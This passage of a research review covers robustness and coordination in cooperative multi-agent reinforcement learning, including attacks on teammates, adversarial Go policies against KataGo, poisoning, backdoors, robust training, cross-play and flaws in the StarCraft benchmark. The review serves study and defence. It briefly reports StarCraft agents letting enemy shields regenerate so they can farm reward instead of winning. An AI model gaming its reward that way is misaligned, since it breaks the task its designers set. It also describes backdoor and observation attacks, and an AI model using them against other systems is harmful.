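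When Li and colleagues used the best settings for each task, undisturbed performance rose by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. They chose and judged the settings with the same measures, so a developer with a new task should expect smaller gains. Early stopping has the same problem, because it selects the version with the highest combined score on these three measures. A better check was to reuse the settings with ERNIE, a robust training method that was not used to choose them. The gains with ERNIE were 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96% respectively, although the environments were the same.

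Some of the advice changes when settings are combined. In a regression on the combined settings, Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE both had negative weights, although the paper recommends them. Parameter sharing had a positive weight, mainly because it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents are interchangeable. Undisturbed returns for MAPPO on other common benchmarks vary just as much:

| Task | Standard settings | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without parameter sharing |
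|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, map 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, map 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| Simulated ant | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| Simulated cheetah | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) nearly triples return on the cheetah task but makes almost no difference in StarCraft. Parameter sharing helps in StarCraft but hurts performance on the cheetah task. Developers therefore have to test these settings on their own task, including under disturbance.

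### One compromised teammate

Attacking one agent can be enough to defeat a whole team. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a team of five QMIX agents in a StarCraft II battle by altering only one agent's observations. The attacker knew the parameters of that agent's network, which is more plausible for an insider than an outsider. It learned which wrong actions would hurt the team most, then altered the observations to make the agent choose them. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

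For comparison, Lin and colleagues also controlled the agent's actions directly:

| What the one agent did | Average reward | Team's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Followed its trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Acted at random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Took the action it valued least | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Followed a policy trained to make the team lose | 9.39 | 0% |

One agent acting at random did nearly as much damage as a trained saboteur. The main weakness was that the team had little redundancy, since in a battle of five against five it could hardly manage without one useful member. A developer could have found this weakness with much less effort by making one agent act at random. The experiment covered one map, one algorithm and one victim, so a team with more redundancy might do better.

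Later attacks needed less access. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), a hostile agent inside the team had no access to its teammates' networks and influenced them only through its own behaviour, which they observed and responded to. The attack led simulated teams into collectively bad outcomes and worked on real robot swarms, which the paper describes as a first.

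Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who could see only the agents' observations and others who had no access to the team at all. The attacks made agents perceive the situation inconsistently, so that they stopped working together, and were effective in tests across 22 environments. Keeping a team's network parameters secret therefore gives an operator only limited protection.

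### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

An attacker can also be an opponent that trains against a fixed policy until it finds a weakness. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with simulated humanoids in two-player contests. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that those humanoids performed below human level, so limited skill might have explained their weakness. Go allowed researchers to test this explanation, because the best Go programs play far better than people.

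KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned through self-play. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". It plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits per move. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an opponent that gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group. The opponent then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges how safe it is.

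The attacker could submit positions to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not see the network's parameters. KataGo lost 97% of games to the attacker at 4,096 search visits per move, and the attack can still succeed at ten million. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs, so a lack of skill on KataGo's part cannot explain its losses.

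The attack also shows that self-play had left KataGo far from an equilibrium, even though it could beat any human in ordinary play, because no opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game. A failed attack would not have shown that KataGo was near an equilibrium, since a different attacker might have succeeded.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to learn. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. The table shows the results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

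| Defence | Attack | Go program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
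| Practice on more positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

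The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. KataGo's retrained networks never lost to the original attacker, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers. The defences also made some new attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% with more search shows. But the programs did not learn a general defence. Most of the new attacks were further versions of the ring, and people can explain to a novice how to defend against all of them.

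Attackers need less computing than defenders because a defender has to find many attacks in advance, while an attacker needs only one that still works. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The newly trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computing that went into its victim.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the type of network did not remove it. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the unusual positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but they did not test this. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of such programs. It cites the earlier attacks without testing a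 newer network, so it is only weak evidence about the current version.

Freezing a team's policies before deployment makes them easier to test but also gives an attacker a fixed target to practise on. Tseng and colleagues mention one alternative, a defender that keeps updating while the attacker learns. However, learning after deployment has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Attacks during training

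Poisoning means tampering with the experience or rewards from which agents learn. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a StarCraft example in which large rewards had their sign reversed. The agents learned to avoid both dying and doing serious damage to their enemies, so they ran away. Any ordinary test would expose such an obvious failure.

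A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual pattern of cars at one junction. Backdoors are hard to find because the team performs normally in every test that does not include the trigger. Operators therefore cannot rely on testing alone and also need to control who can change the training data.

### Training against a worst case

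Robust training is in effect a game against an imagined adversary that picks the worst disturbance from a set. The main design choice is what the adversary may control.

M3DDPG, a 2019 version of MADDPG, trains each agent as if the other agents' actions will deviate slightly in whichever direction hurts that agent most. Li and colleagues note that agents trained to withstand small deviations by everyone failed when a single agent deviated a lot.

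*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) studies teams in which any agent might be hostile and the others do not know which one. "Byzantine" is a distributed computing term for components that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. Each agent has to form a belief about its teammates' loyalty from what it observes. The paper's method, EIR-MAPPO, was as robust in its tests as an ideal defence that knew which agents were hostile. In StarCraft, its agents kept concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, while agents trained with other methods spread theirs. But Li and colleagues report that EIR-MAPPO remains vulnerable to disturbed observations, which its training did not include.

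Value decomposition poses a further problem, because each agent must choose its own action without consulting the others. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, illustrate it with two agents that each choose between two options, here called A and B. The environment may be in either of two conditions, and the team's value is the sum of the agents' utilities, as in VDN:

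| | Agent 1 chooses A | Agent 1 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Condition 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If each agent guards against its own worst case, agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. Together they earn 1.0 in condition 1 but only 0.6 in condition 2. If both chose A, they would earn 0.7 in either condition. Adding the agents' separate worst cases undervalues this safer pair at 0 + 0.5, because the 0 occurs in condition 1 and the 0.5 in condition 2.

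The solution is to define the worst case once, for the value of the whole team. Training then adjusts the individual utilities so that the agents, choosing separately, produce the joint action with the best worst case. Qu and colleagues built versions of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN (a related method with looser restrictions on how utilities combine) that aim to do this. If the real conditions lie within the set, the team's value has a theoretical lower bound. A later section examines this kind of guarantee.

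The theory assumes that the disturbance can differ between joint actions and that the chosen decomposition fits every condition in the set. In the example, the four worst-case values would be 0.7 if both agents choose A, 0.7 if both choose B, and 0.4 and 0.6 if they choose differently. Neither a sum nor a monotonic mixture can represent these values, for the same reason that neither can represent the matching game in the first section. The robust versions of VDN and QMIX can therefore only approximate the answer in such cases.

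A parameter ρ sets how large a disturbance the team prepares for. The simplest version, called contamination, supposes that with probability ρ the next situation could be anything. If the worst possible situation is worth zero, the value that training aims for becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) × (value of the next situation)

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.997 and ρ = 0.1, the effective discount factor is about 0.897. An ordinary team with a lower discount factor is therefore the obvious comparison, but the experiments do not include one. The assumption about zero also fits the paper's main test poorly, because rewards there are never positive and zero is the best possible value. The paper describes a shift that makes the reported returns positive, but it does not describe one for training. The other version, total variation, limits how far the probabilities of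 the next situation can move from those in training.

### Does robustness cost ordinary performance?

The main test was a simulated building in which each agent heats or cools one zone. Apart from a rival robust method, which trained on five climates, all teams trained on weather from Tucson. The table shows scores for Tucson in a different season and for New York in a different season, where 1 is the best possible score:

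| Test and training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tucson, new season** | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.877 | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.861 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.825 |
| Rival robust method | 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.508 |
| **New York, new season** | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
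| Robust, contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |
| Rival robust method | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |

The total-variation version beat ordinary training in all six comparisons, but each score averages only five training runs. In New York, its gain for VDN is about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing, but its gains for QMIX and QTRAN are about 0.6 and 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The contamination version did slightly worse than ordinary VDN in Tucson.

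In a StarCraft test, Qu and colleagues added noise to the enemies' observed positions. Robust training improved the win rate when ρ was small, but larger values made the agents too cautious and the improvement shrank or disappeared.

Their most surprising finding is that in several cases the robust teams did better than ordinary ones even in the environment where both had trained, although robust training is supposed to sacrifice some ordinary performance for protection. Similarly, EIR-MAPPO performed about as well as MAPPO when nobody attacked the team.

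The trade-off still exists because, by definition, no policy can beat the best ordinary policy in the conditions for which ordinary training optimises. If a robust team does better there, ordinary training has failed to find that best policy. This is consistent with Qu and colleagues' explanation that robust training reduces errors that arise because agents see only part of the situation and decide separately. All their building teams trained for 600 simulated days, and the ordinary teams might catch up with longer or better training.

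The finding also does not extend to robust training in general. The rival method scored between 0.25 and 0.40 less than ordinary training in the new Tucson season, a large loss from being cautious in a familiar climate. The result for small values of ρ also depends on choosing ρ well. Qu and colleagues chose it using weather from Tampa and Honolulu, so they had some examples of unfamiliar conditions. A developer without such examples would have to guess how far reality will differ from the simulator.

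Robustness can be hard to achieve even when it doesn't inherently reduce performance. Tseng and colleagues note that playing Go well doesn't fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit, yet in their tests new attackers still beat every defended program.

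## Do agents that work well with their training partners work with strangers?

A teammate that is neither faulty nor hostile can still make a trained team fail if it learned a different way of doing the same task. The robots in the earlier corridor example can pass each other on either side, as long as they all keep to the same side. Suppose a warehouse whose robots pass on the left buys more from a supplier whose robots pass on the right. Each fleet works on its own, but robots from different fleets block each other.

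### How conventions form

Passing on the left is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only among agents that learned it together. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) compare it to two chess players greeting each other, one with a handshake and the other with a fist bump. Either greeting works if both players use it.

Training starts with random network weights and random exploration, so in one run the agents may happen to match on the left slightly more often. Each match earns a reward that makes both agents more likely to choose left, and the more often one agent chooses left, the better left becomes for the other. Eventually both always choose left. A run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) can settle on the right in the same way. Teammates have no reason to abandon a convention that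 works. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with competitive games, where opponents keep exploiting each other's habits.

Conventions can also carry information. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. One team may use a hint about blue to mean "play this card", while another uses a hint about red. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. Twenty-four codes give each number its own signal, and all work equally well if Alice and Bob use the same one.

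### Self-play and cross-play scores

The self-play score measures how well agents do with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score how well they do with partners from a separate training run. For two-agent teams from n runs, the averages are

SP = (1/n) Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²)

XP = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²)

where J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) is the expected return when the first agent comes from run i and the second from run j. The gap is SP − XP.

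Suppose a designer trains the corridor robots with four seeds. Two runs learn "pass left" and two learn "pass right". A match pays 10 and a mismatch 0:

| | Left, run 1 | Left, run 2 | Right, run 3 | Right, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left, run 1** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Left, run 2** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right, run 3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Right, run 4** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The diagonal gives a self-play score of 10. Of the twelve other cells, four contain 10 and eight contain 0, so the cross-play score is 40/12, or about 3.3, and the gap is about 6.7. No pairing earns 3.3, since each scores either 10 or 0. The gap also depends on luck. If each run is equally likely to learn either side, all four will agree one time in eight, and the gap will be zero even though the convention is just as arbitrary.

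More agents allow more conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents start from the centre of a small grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide up in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored an average of 990 with their own partners and 77 with partners from other runs.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also mean that agents play badly with everyone. In one Overcooked kitchen that Kang and colleagues tested, a method called MEP had a smaller gap than their own method but was a much worse partner. MEP scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play, while their method scored 193 and 160.

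### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar states

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version that became a standard test of coordination with strangers. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked why agents fail this test. A stranger may follow an incompatible convention, or it may just move differently and lead the agent into situations that never came up in training.

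To separate these causes, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play with episodes that started from a wider range of states. They collected those states by pairing the agents with each other and saving every tenth state. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap with added states |
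|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

In Counter Circuit, some pairs of strangers scored as well as training partners, but many scored poorly and some failed entirely. When the agents also trained on the added states, no pair failed entirely, and the gap between strangers and training partners shrank by 58%. It shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination and by 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap comes largely from states the agents had never encountered in training. The Forced Coordination result fits that conclusion well, but most of the gap remained in Coordination Ring. The added states also came from games among the same agents that were later tested together,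 so an agent from outside that group could still produce unfamiliar states.

They then designed kitchens where conventions matter more. Only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to find out what to make. Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. Strangers did not understand the signals, and either stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish, which lost them points. In one such kitchen the average score was 194 in self-play and −30 in cross-play. Adding states raised the cross-play score only to −12 and lowered the self-play score to 137.

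### Agents that ignore their partners

Agents that have learned the same routine may not need to observe their partners. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) demonstrated this with a four-agent game. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, and the team earns reward for correct predictions.

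Agents with memory scored 9.97, close to the best possible, and agents without memory scored 9.59. But "blind" agents, which received no observations, still scored about 9. They had settled on fixed, predictable actions, so they didn't need observations. Even when agents did receive observations, their actions depended very little on those observations or on memory.

Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules and did not adapt. Scores dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent. They also trained new agents from scratch alongside two fixed partners that cycled through actions from a random starting point. The same networks with memory learned to identify and predict the cycle, so the drop was not caused by a lack of ability. Networks without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. This is one deliberately simple game,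 but it shows that agents can score near-perfectly in self-play while ignoring their partners completely.

### What each remedy assumes about the stranger

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without practicing together first. In the strict version, developers agree on a training method, then train their agents separately without sharing the agents or random seeds.

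Other-Play, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced, stops agents from relying on choices that are interchangeable. It maximises

OP(π) = E_φ[ XP(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right or exchanging two colours in Hanabi, and φ(π) is the same joint policy after relabelling. An agent that always passes on the left therefore meets a partner that passes on the right half the time, and averages 5. Suppose the corridor also has a marked lane that pays 8 if both robots use it. No relabelling turns the marked lane into anything else, so Other-Play chooses it, and two robots trained separately will earn 8 together. They give up 2 points compared with a pair that shares a convention.

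This method works if the stranger reasoned the same way. A robot waiting in the marked lane gets no reward with a person who always passes on the left. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and the original paper says it is no "silver bullet". Muglich and colleagues relax the need for this list by learning which relabellings preserve the returns of good policies. Their agents coordinated better with strangers than agents given only the game's exact symmetries.

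Another approach is to train an agent with varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains several self-play teams, keeps copies from early, middle and late in training to represent different levels of skill, and trains one agent to work with all of them. This approach assumes that a stranger will resemble one of these partners. In the four-goal task, it raised the cross-play score from 77 to only 236. Kang and colleagues reached 957 by penalising partners for entering certain states, which forced them to find different routes to the goals.

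Even a varied collection of training partners may not teach an agent to adapt. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, Bob learns the true number after each of 16 rounds, so he could work out a new partner's code during play. But as the number of training partners grew, a single agent trained with all of them tended towards one compromise policy. Ni and colleagues got better results by sorting partners into groups, training a specialist for each group, and choosing a specialist based on what the new partner seemed to intend.

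Jha and colleagues varied the environment instead. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent in self-play across a vast number of generated kitchens. No fixed sequence of moves works in all of them, so the agent has to learn more general habits, such as staying out of its partner's way. The method relies on the assumption that strangers will find the same habits useful, and it requires a way to generate suitable environments.

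This training does not remove every convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested CEC on a task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. CEC agents coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners, because changing the locations does not determine which goal to choose. When they also varied the partners during training, agents scored about twice as high as CEC agents with new partners in new locations.

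### Do random seeds stand in for independent builders?

Most cross-play tests use one team's code and change only the seed, but independently built agents would also differ in their programming details. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues measured how much those details matter. They used Other-Play to train 176 policies in a cooperative game called Yokai, using 22 implementations with eight seeds each. The implementations differed in details such as network type, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. The researchers discarded eleven of the implementations because their self-play scores were too low.

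Among the remaining 11, agents from different seeds of the same implementation averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. Given the uncertainty, the true gap could be about 0.3 points, but not large. This is good evidence that different seeds are an adequate substitute for different implementations in this case. But it covers only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method, and the same researchers chose all the variations. Separate companies might interpret the method's description in ways that nobody on one team would think of.

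They might also use different methods, which the test leaves out by design. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) studied that case in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, using a simulated lunar lander in which one agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 280 points with new partners made by the same procedure, but 48 points less with partners made by three other procedures. The drop was 35 points for agents from another population-based method. A cross-play score between seeds would therefore probably be too optimistic for the warehouse with two suppliers.

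Simmons and colleagues trained their own agents with simulated partners that had human-like reaction delays and limited perception. These agents scored 63 points higher with other kinds of partner than with their training partners, but mainly because the training partners were the hardest to work with. When tested with the same unfamiliar partners as agents trained by the two population-based methods, they did about as well.

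### People as partners

When Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with a program that imitated human players, the agents did much worse than agents trained to work with that program. The self-play agents also did worse with real people, but the gap was smaller, perhaps because people can work around a partner's odd habits.

Methods that score higher with artificial partners can also score lower with people. Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people to play in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. In simulated cross-play, CEC had beaten E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random partner and teaches it to predict that partner's actions, but E3T scored higher with people. Kang and colleagues' cross-play results differ even more from the results with people. In the same kitchens, E3T scored 38 and 98, far below Fictitious Co-Play's 107 and 166, yet people in the study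 by Jha and colleagues scored more with E3T than with Fictitious Co-Play. The two studies trained their agents separately, which may explain part of the difference.

Score also poorly predicted which partner people liked. Participants rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and CEC collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to its human partner, which lowers the score when that person is playing badly. An operator choosing a robot to work beside people might reasonably accept a slightly lower score in exchange for fewer collisions.

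More recent studies have found better agreement between tests with simulated partners and tests with people. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with 73 people, and their own method came first in cross-play, with imitated humans, and with real humans. Kang and colleagues had the same result with 40 people in five kitchens. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 people and reports that an agent that infers its partner's strategy outscored two rivals. These results are encouraging, but in each study the researchers' own method won, and all three used short sessions of cooking games. Someone who works with the same robots for months will keep adapting to them, which brings back the problem of partners that learn.

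Hanabi has a more demanding test, although so far only with imitated people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial players from more than 147,000 human games, then refined them with reinforcement learning that kept their play close to the human style. Other agents each played 1,000 two-player games with them, for a maximum score of 25:

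| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with an imitation of human players | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |

Off-Belief Learning, which discourages agents from reading hidden meanings into each other's moves, did best without using any human data. Many Other-Play games went well, but others scored zero, which happens after three mistakes. Its median is therefore much higher than its mean, and an average alone would not show the risk of scoring zero.

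These artificial players represent a particular kind of person, because all the games came from one website whose players share a set of conventions. An agent that suits them might confuse a family playing at home. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the artificial players still need validation in games with real people.

People also act more slowly than ordinary trained agents. In a pilot by Simmons and colleagues, 20 people flying the lander alone pressed the side thrusters about 0.9 times a second. Ordinary trained agents pressed them 6.1 times a second, and agents with simulated human limits 1.6 times. Every method they tested scored lowest with the slower, less consistent partners. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, averaged about 183 with them and 280 with partners of its own kind. Cross-play among fast, precise agents may therefore overstate how well an agent will do with people. Simmons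 and colleagues plan to check whether the cross-play rankings hold by having 100 people fly with four types of agent.

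## Does a high benchmark score show that a team can coordinate?

Researchers usually test agents with the partners they trained with, in one of a few shared test environments called benchmarks. A high score shows that the team can do the task, but it shows coordination only if the task requires it. Researchers have studied whether it does most closely for a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II.

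### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced these battles as a benchmark, usually called SMAC. In each of its 14 scenarios, a team of learned agents, each controlling one unit, fights an army that the game's scripted program controls. An agent sees other units within a radius of nine, can shoot enemies within a radius of six, and cannot tell an out-of-sight teammate from a dead one. The team wins if it destroys the enemy before time runs out, and its score is the percentage of test battles it wins.

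Several scenarios require a particular tactic. In one, three units can win only by retreating and shooting while five stronger enemies chase them. In another, six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 enemies. A simple program that sent the whole team after the nearest enemy did poorly, which suggested that the scenarios needed more complex behaviour.

Before SMAC, researchers often tested cooperative methods on one-off problems, some very simple or tuned to the method under test. SMAC gave everyone the same maps, opponent and default reward, and free code for five algorithms. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers and found that only one other benchmark rivalled SMAC in use. Many papers reported tests in only one environment. By 2021, the best win rates on most popular SMAC maps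 were at or near 100%.

Agents earn rewards for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning, so they can get a high return without winning. Some enemy units have shields that regenerate. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, which earned more reward than killing the enemy.

### Winning without observing anything

If a battle always starts and unfolds the same way, a team can win by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Similarly, if a traffic simulator sends the same cars at the same times in every run, the lights could learn a fixed timetable and do as well as lights that respond to their detectors.

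Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested SMAC for this weakness. They trained "blind" policies that received only the agent's identity and the current time step, and compared them with policies given the usual observations. Training still used the full state, but the blind agents could not see any teammates or enemies while they played.

Blind agents trained with MAPPO did as well as sighted ones on several maps, including one with 24 units on each side. On others, such as one with 27 units against 30, sight helped a great deal, but the blind agents still won often. Ellis and colleagues then tried QMIX on the maps that blind MAPPO agents had not completely solved. At least one of the two methods learned a good blind policy on all but four SMAC maps.

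They also tried to predict QMIX's value estimates from the time step alone, with every feature of the state and observations hidden. The error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode.

These results show that on many maps a high win rate is no evidence that agents respond to what they see. They do not show that sighted agents ignored the enemy, since those agents did better overall than blind ones. A blind team coordinates in a narrow sense, because its members have learned to act together at the right moments, but it cannot adjust if a teammate dies early or the enemy takes a different route.

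### How SMACv2 changed the task

Ellis and colleagues made three changes:

- The game draws each team's units at random in every episode.
- Starting positions are random. The two sides either mirror each other or the enemy surrounds the team.
- Units have their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of two, instead of identical ones.

Blind agents then failed to learn a good policy on any map. SMACv2 was also harder for sighted agents, which had very low win rates when the enemy had extra units, especially in battles of 20 against 23. Test episodes draw units with the same probabilities as training episodes, so the benchmark tests agents on new combinations of familiar unit types but not on new types.

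A further version, the extended partial observability challenge, makes agents depend on what their teammates know. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it normally, but in the recommended setting no other agent can see that enemy for the rest of the episode, even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these six-against-five battles when every agent could see the enemies, but struggled when only the first agent to spot each enemy could see it.

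The original SMAC also has no noise in its observations. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses an older problem to explain why this matters. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each agent loses 1 point when it listens and gets a hint that is correct 85% of the time. If both open the safe door, they earn 20 points, and if both open the tiger's door, they lose 50.

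Suppose one agent has heard the tiger on the left and the other has heard it on the right. The hints cancel out, so opening either door together gives an average reward of (20 − 50)/2 = −15. Listening again is better, with a reward of −2. But a value function that uses the true state during training receives the tiger's location as input, so it assigns 20 to opening the safe door. Training of this kind can therefore favour a risky action that the agents' observations don't justify. Phan and colleagues suspect that SMAC's lack of noise partly explains why such methods succeed there. They built a noisier version, MessySMAC, on which their own method beat methods trained on the true state, although it was only competitive on the original maps.

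SMAC and SMACv2 use the game's scripted opponent. *HLSMAC* (2025) describes a 2024 variant, SMAC-Hard, that randomises the opponent's strategy because algorithms had exploited weaknesses in a fixed one. In *StarCraft+* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues instead make trained teams fight each other.

### Four probes of a team's behaviour

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended the examination to 37 scenarios from seven sets of tasks. A Dec-POMDP is supposed to be hard because agents must remember what they can no longer see and coordinate with teammates who know different things. They asked whether trained agents do either.

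The experiments compared recurrent networks, which have a memory, with feed-forward networks, which react only to the current observation. Both types were trained with MAPPO and with IPPO, its independent-learning counterpart, using ten random seeds for each version. Memory counted as useful in a scenario if the recurrent agents earned significantly higher returns and their actions depended on their history.

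Four further measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z. For example, if a traffic light's current detector readings leave two phases equally likely, but its earlier readings determine which one it will choose, the earlier readings provide one bit of information about the action.

In the formulas below, oᵢ and aᵢ are agent i's current observation and action, and hᵢ is its history before the current step.

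**History use** is what an agent's past reveals about its action beyond its current observation:

I(hᵢ; aᵢ | oᵢ)

**Private information flow** is what agent i's history and observation reveal about agent j's action beyond everything agent j has seen and done itself:

I(hᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ, oⱼ)

**Same-moment coupling** is what one agent's action reveals about another's at the same step, beyond both agents' current observations:

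I(aᵢ; aⱼ | oᵢ, oⱼ)

**Influence over time** is what agent i's past reveals about agent j's current action beyond agent j's own past, averaged over the T steps of an episode:

(1/T) Σₜ I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

Tessera and colleagues divided each measure by the uncertainty to be explained, so that it ranges from 0 to 1. They also shuffled each agent's actions within episodes and recalculated the measures, because estimates from limited data can be above zero by chance. They counted a property as present if the real value exceeded the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one training set-up.

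This rule makes it easy for a property to count as present, because chance alone can push a value above an average. A finding that a property is absent is therefore stronger evidence than a finding that it is present. The measures detect statistical dependence, not causation. For example, the actions of two traffic lights that follow the same clock may be closely linked even though neither light affects the other.

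### What the probes found

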